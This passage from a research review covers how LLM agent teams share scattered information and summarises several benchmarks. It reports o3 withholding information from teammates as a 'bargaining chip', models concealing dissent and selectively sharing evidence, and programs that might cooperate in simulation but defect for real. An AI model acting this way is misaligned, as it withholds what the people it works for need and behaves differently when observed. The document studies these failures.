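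When agents can prove their private facts, they may disclose them without any condition. The seller with the best goods would prove their quality, the next best would then have to do the same, and eventually buyers would take silence as a bad sign. Economists call this unravelling. It can fail when others could exploit the revealed information, so a condition on disclosure may still be needed.

DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate this objection with two countries on the brink of war. One has a strong army and would get better terms if it could prove this. But inspectors who assess its strength would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Suppose the other country would gain 2 from a surprise attack on the weak point and lose 3 from one on the wrong place. Without the inspection, it would lose 0.5 on average by guessing, so it doesn't attack. After the inspection, it would gain 2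 for certain. The strong country therefore refuses the inspection, and the war goes ahead.

They reply that the strong country can choose to reveal its secrets only to a program that commits to accepting the peaceful settlement and not attacking the weak point. The condition covers how the other side uses the information as well as what it reveals in return. This works only if the commitment is binding, because the strong country can't take the information back.

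The program may also reveal secrets before the other side has agreed to anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy's code separate from the private data. Alternatively, copies of both agents could read each other's full code inside a secure box, like the sealed hardware for selling inventions. The copies would report only the decisions and the facts that both programs agree to disclose, and the box would delete its contents if either copy tried to send out anything else.

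Requiring an exact match would make these programs as fragile as Tennenholtz's, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also adapt Oesterheld's simulating program. Their version occasionally cooperates and discloses without checking. If it does so 1% of the time, a defector can exploit this to gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game. The design also hides how many layers of simulation each program is in, because a program with that information could cooperate in every simulation and defect in the real game.

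DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither current AI systems nor human institutions can meet these requirements. An agent would have to show that the code it shares controls its behaviour. Neural networks trained separately by different companies may be unable to read each other's commitments. The agents also need compatible ideas of which outcome to aim for. If a bike is worth 10 to the buyer and 6 to the seller, the buyer's principal might submit a program that accepts only a price of 7, and the seller's principal one that accepts only 9. Each program would then classify the other as a defector and reject the trade.

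## Agents with the same goal and different pieces of the facts

Suppose the two delivery companies merge, so that both agents work for the same owner. Neither agent now gains by neglecting the other's parcels or hiding information. But if only one knows that snow has closed a road and only the other knows which parcels are urgent, they can still send the wrong van. Because their interests don't conflict, teams like this show how much agents lose from scattered information alone.

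### A team's planning problem

The standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), a partially observable stochastic game with a single reward for the whole team. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) write this reward as R(s, a¹, …, aᵐ), because it depends on the state s and the actions of all m agents.

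An agent's policy specifies an action for every sequence of observations the agent might make. The planner has to find in advance the combination of policies with the highest expected total reward over T steps.

Agents on a team share the same goal, so they don't need rules that make honesty worthwhile, as traders with private information and separate rewards do. If team members could share all their observations freely, they would face the same problem as a single agent that had all those observations. Planning becomes harder when communication is slow or impossible, as when two robots push a box together and lose time whenever they exchange messages.

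Bernstein and colleagues proved that this problem is NEXP-complete (complete for nondeterministic exponential time) for two or more agents, so no method can solve every case in polynomial time. The worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time, whereas exact methods for a single agent with partial observations need only exponential time.

The proof uses a tiling game that shows where the difficulty comes from. The environment picks two cells of a large grid and reveals the coordinates of one to each agent, bit by bit. Each agent then chooses a tile for its cell without knowing the other agent's cell. If the cells are neighbours, the tiles must fit together, and if they are the same cell, the tiles must be identical. An agent that saw both cells would only have to find two suitable tiles, but two separate agents can be sure of success only if they have agreed beforehand on a tile for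 every cell. On a grid 1,024 cells wide, revealing the coordinates takes 40 steps, but the plan has to cover more than a million cells, and four more steps quadruple that number.

Some restrictions make planning easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) considers teams whose combined observations reveal the whole state. If no agent's actions affect what happens to the others or what they see, planning becomes NP-complete. If the team also has a single goal state and every action carries the same penalty, planning takes only polynomial time.

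LLM agents can usually avoid the problem by talking, because sending a message takes little time or compute. A team that shared everything relevant should do about as well as one agent with all the facts.

### A hidden profile

Suppose three agents choose between options A and B, and the option with more merits is better. All three know A's three merits. B has six merits, but each agent knows only two of them, and no two agents know the same one. Each agent sees A ahead by 3 to 2, so all three vote for A. If they pooled their facts, they would see B ahead by 6 to 3. If each merit is worth 1, the vote gets them half the value they could have had.

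One fact from each agent could correct the mistake. If every agent mentions a merit of B, each then knows four merits of B and three of A, so all three prefer B. But if each agent picks one of its five facts at random, all three mention a merit of B only 6% of the time (0.4³). Otherwise, at most one agent comes to prefer B. If the agents argue for their current favourite, they mention only merits of A, which the others already know.

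Facts that several agents know also come up more often, because more agents can mention them. If each agent has a 40% chance of mentioning each fact it knows, a fact that all three know comes up 78% of the time, compared with 40% for a fact that only one knows.

Social psychologists call this situation a hidden profile, a concept Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985. *Consilience* (2026) describes a later meta-analysis, which found that human groups discussed facts all members knew more than facts only one member knew, and that they reached the right answer less often than groups whose members all had the full information.

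*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate people. They all know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, and that East Town and West City have shelter ready. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge to West City, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out both towns and leave North Hill, which people can still reach by road. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

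Across 15 models, all of which now have successors, teams chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The best teams, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67%, compared with 98% for the same model with all the facts. In a separate comparison on three tasks, GPT-4.1 teams reached 23%, compared with 73% for single GPT-4.1 agents with all the facts. Human groups reached 39% on those tasks, compared with 60% for individuals with all the facts.

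Li and colleagues made every agent disclose everything it knew in the first round, to test whether teams failed because agents didn't share the facts or because they didn't use them. On 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 4% to 93% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 98% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These teams could use the facts once they had them, so nearly all of their lost accuracy came from not sharing.

Asking GPT-4.1 agents to share everything raised accuracy on the three tasks to only 47%. Longer conversation partly makes up for missing disclosure between traders, but these teams did no better with 20 rounds than with 15. A procedure that required each agent to state one or two relevant facts and a reason why the current favourite might be wrong, for two rounds, worked much better. Each agent then summed up the evidence and voted. On the 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 80%, even though the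 agents weren't told that their information differed.

### Teams that talk, compared with pooled facts

An agent may share more readily if it can see what is missing. *AsymPuzl* (Cadet, Koh and Chin, 2025) gave one agent the position and shape of each puzzle piece, and the other the shape and colour. The agents exchanged messages every turn and could solve any puzzle in two turns by sending everything they knew. Most models solved every puzzle when a single agent had all the information. GPT-5 teams and Claude 4.0 teams also solved all 30 five-piece puzzles, so splitting the information did not lower their success rate. Without feedback on their progress, Claude 3.5 teams solved 67%, GPT-4o teams 43%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.2 teams none. The weaker models tended to send one fact at a time or to ignore messages.

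More feedback about the partner sometimes lowered performance. Claude 3.5 teams solved 83% of the puzzles when both agents learned whether each had finished, but 37% when they also learned which positions each had wrong. An agent couldn't see its partner's puzzle, so a list of its partner's errors was of little use. GPT-4o teams also did worse with the longer feedback, while GPT-OSS-120B teams did slightly better.

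Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, tested harder decisions in 180 tasks, with up to six rounds of discussion. In two-thirds of the tasks, two agents planned a menu together, each knowing different facts about the ingredients and guests. In the rest, a leader and two workers divided up jobs, and each agent knew its own resources but only some of the shared ones. A plan's score was the percentage of the best possible reward it earned, or zero if it exceeded a resource limit.

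On menus with numerical facts, GPT-5.1 teams scored 96 and a single agent with all the facts scored 97. When some facts were described in ordinary language, the teams scored 56 and the single agent 91. The teams' loss came from the 40% of their menus that were impossible to make, since the rest averaged about 93.

For the job-allocation tasks, Wang and colleagues also tested teams whose members all had the full information and still discussed the decision.

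| Model | Scattered facts, discussion | All facts, one agent | All facts, discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80 | 92 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53 | 80 | 88 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60 | 59 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50 | 41 | 55 |

Discussion helped even when every agent already had all the facts, apparently because agents caught errors. Comparing a team with a single agent can therefore hide how much splitting up the facts hurts performance. GLM-4.7 teams with split facts matched a single agent that had all the facts, but scored 19 points lower than teams in which every agent had them.

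In another version of the tasks, agents could use a solver that calculated the best plan from their current beliefs. In job allocation, the solver's last plan for GPT-5.1 would have scored 97, so the agents had learned nearly everything they needed. But they never adopted its plan exactly, and their own plans scored 76. The GLM-4.7 agents had less accurate beliefs, so the solver's plan would have scored only 78, and their own plans scored even lower, at 64.

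*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that agents often fail to use what they receive. Data was split among 2 to 100 agents, who had to find, for example, the largest number or the sorted order of the whole list. With two agents, GPT-OSS-120B lost between 15% and 49% of its single-agent success rate, depending on the type of task. With 50 agents, it lost 80% to 100% on all but the simplest type. On the simplest tasks, 88% of DeepSeek-V3.1's answers were close to correct, but only 62% were exactly right. *Silo-Bench* interprets this gap as a failure to combine facts that the agents had already exchanged. But an answer can also come close when one agent's data never arrived, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from a test that forces agents to disclose their data.

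### Better communicators, worse teams

In *CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026), three "directors" each see one side of a target structure made of coloured blocks. They send messages to a builder, which sees the board but not the target and makes one move per turn. The paper tests fifteen models as directors, always with GPT-4o mini as the builder. After 20 turns, Gemini 3 Flash teams had 72% of the blocks right, teams of the small open model Mistral 7B had 67%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 teams had 33%. The main experiment has no team with pooled views, so it doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from the directors having different information.

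An LLM judge scored the seven proprietary models higher on average than the eight open ones for working out which block was missing (0.83 against 0.66). It also scored them higher for adding something new from their own viewpoint and addressing conflicts with other directors (0.64 against 0.50). But the proprietary models' teams made less progress, averaging 0.39 against 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1.

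The reason seems to be how often directors asked the builder to remove blocks. Directors that made the most use of their own view asked for the most removals, even early on, when there was little to correct. Removing a correct block wastes a turn, and so does putting it back. Across the 15 models, unnecessary removals accounted for 61% of the variation in progress. Adding directors' use of their own view as a second predictor raised this only to 63%. Nath and colleagues call the pattern a "correction spiral".

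Fifteen models are few for an analysis like this, and no human checked the scores from the judge, GPT-4o mini. The builder also received a list of up to five moves that the researchers had verified as progress. A vague director might therefore have left the builder to pick a good move from the list, while a precise but mistaken director might have steered it away from one. Precise directors might do better with a builder that had no such list.

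### Seeing, sharing and predicting without talk

In *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026), two LLM agents that could not converse did 1,000 household tasks in a simulator, one playing a robot and the other a human. They knew the layout of the house but had to find the objects. The researchers tested every combination of three aids: seeing what a partner in the same room was doing, automatically exchanging knowledge about objects with a partner in the same room, and being told to predict the partner's next action before choosing one's own. The table shows some of the results for DeepSeek V3.2.

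| Aid | Tasks completed | Simulator steps | Unnecessary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 3,857 | 38.2% |
| See partner | 83.6% | 3,112 | 28.1% |
| Exchange object facts | 82.2% | 2,951 | 34.8% |
| See and exchange | 82.4% | 2,794 | 27.5% |
| Predict | 75.2% | 5,486 | 35.0% |
| See, exchange and predict | 80.0% | 3,551 | 27.0% |

Seeing the partner mainly reduced unnecessary work, while exchanging facts mainly saved time. Two Llama models also played with complete knowledge of the house. Both needed 43% fewer steps per task than with no aids, but 86% to 94% of the unnecessary work remained. With complete knowledge, the larger model completed 77% of its tasks, about the same as its best result with partial information. Scattered facts therefore slowed the larger model rather than making it fail, and most of both models' unnecessary work had another cause.

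Instructing agents to predict what their partner would do lowered the completion rate in 15 of 16 comparisons across the four models, though each setting ran only once. Without full information, even the best predictor got the general type of action right only 35% of the time when scored strictly on the partner's next action. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that agents sometimes skipped a job because they wrongly expected their partner to do it. The instruction also made the prompt longer, which may have contributed to the drop.

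Agents can also perform worse when they receive facts they did not ask for. For the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, exchanging facts about objects lowered the completion rate from 61% to 54%, but combining this with a view of the partner brought it to 62%. The exchanged facts were not labelled with their source, so the small model may not have realised that a cup was in a new place because its partner had moved it, although the researchers did not test this explanation.

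### Withholding with nothing to gain

Agents sometimes hold back facts even when a teammate asks for them. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), ten agents worked on tasks that each needed four pieces of information. A public directory showed who held each piece. Sending a piece carried no penalty, the sender kept a copy, and the agents were told to maximise the group's revenue. A simple program that requested every missing piece, answered every request and submitted finished tasks completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro teams completed 79% as many, o3-mini teams 50%, and teams of the more capable o3 only 17%.

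Yadav and colleagues then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system answered all requests, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the tasks. When the system made the requests and o3 answered them, it reached only 15%. In its private notes, o3 called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip". It also planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", although it would have kept a copy of whatever it sent. A bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece sent nearly tripled the output of o3's teams.

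Some low scores in this test may have causes other than deliberate withholding. In the ordinary runs, o3-mini's truthful replies amounted to 95% of the requests it received, but its score fell from 50% to 17% when the system made the requests, asking every holder of every missing piece in every round. The number of requests may have overwhelmed the model.

An agent can also withhold an opinion. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, asked team members for a public answer and a private one in each round. Their model of discussion has three rates. An agent that privately disagrees with the majority publicly goes along with it at rate c. An agent that does so also adopts the majority's answer privately at rate a. Open disagreement leads agents to reconsider, and γ is the net rate at which this moves them towards the right answer.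 A small minority with the right answer grows only if corrections outnumber conversions:

(1 − c)γ > ca, or c < γ/(γ + a)

If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the team can recover as long as agents hide less than 55% of their disagreement. If a falls to 0.2, the limit rises to 75%.

Across nine models, teams generally gained less from discussion the further they were above this limit, although the pattern was unclear on one of the four sets of tasks. Reasoning models hid their disagreement less often, but they adopted the majority's answer more readily, which lowered the limit. They also tended to share evidence for their own answer and withhold contrary evidence. GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, shared more of the decisive evidence with its team and gained more from discussion. The private answers are replies to a different prompt, so they may not reveal what a model believes.

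### Failures that would look strategic

If these agents had conflicting interests, an observer could easily mistake several of their failures for strategy. Withholding facts would look like protecting a bargaining position, and sharing only favourable evidence would look like a seller's selective disclosure. Skipping a job that the partner was expected to do would look like free-riding, and repeated removals would look like sabotage. Silence is especially hard to interpret, because a seller that hides a defect produces the same transcript as one that doesn't think to mention it. Ignoring a solver's better plan or a partner's useful message would more probably look like a mistake, because it lowers the agent's own payoff. But an agent that ignores an offer because it has misread it may seem to be holding out for a better price.

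Researchers could separate failures caused by conflicting interests from other failures by running the same market again with a shared reward. Suppose sellers omit a known defect from 60% of listings when they profit from the sale, and from 35% when buyer and seller share the total gain. The conflict of interest would then account for 25 of the 60 percentage points. Erlei and Meub's expert markets include a similar comparison. GPT-5.1 experts that maximised the total payoff hardly ever cheated, so an inability to choose the right treatment can't explain why experts that maximised their own payoff cheated. In the auctions where full disclosure led to greedy prices, telling all six traders to maximise the total gain would show how many trades fail even without greed.

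Paying agents to share is a less reliable test of whether they withhold information for gain. A seller that hides a defect for profit should disclose it if the payment exceeds that profit. But o3 also shared much more when offered a small bonus, even though it had nothing to gain by withholding.
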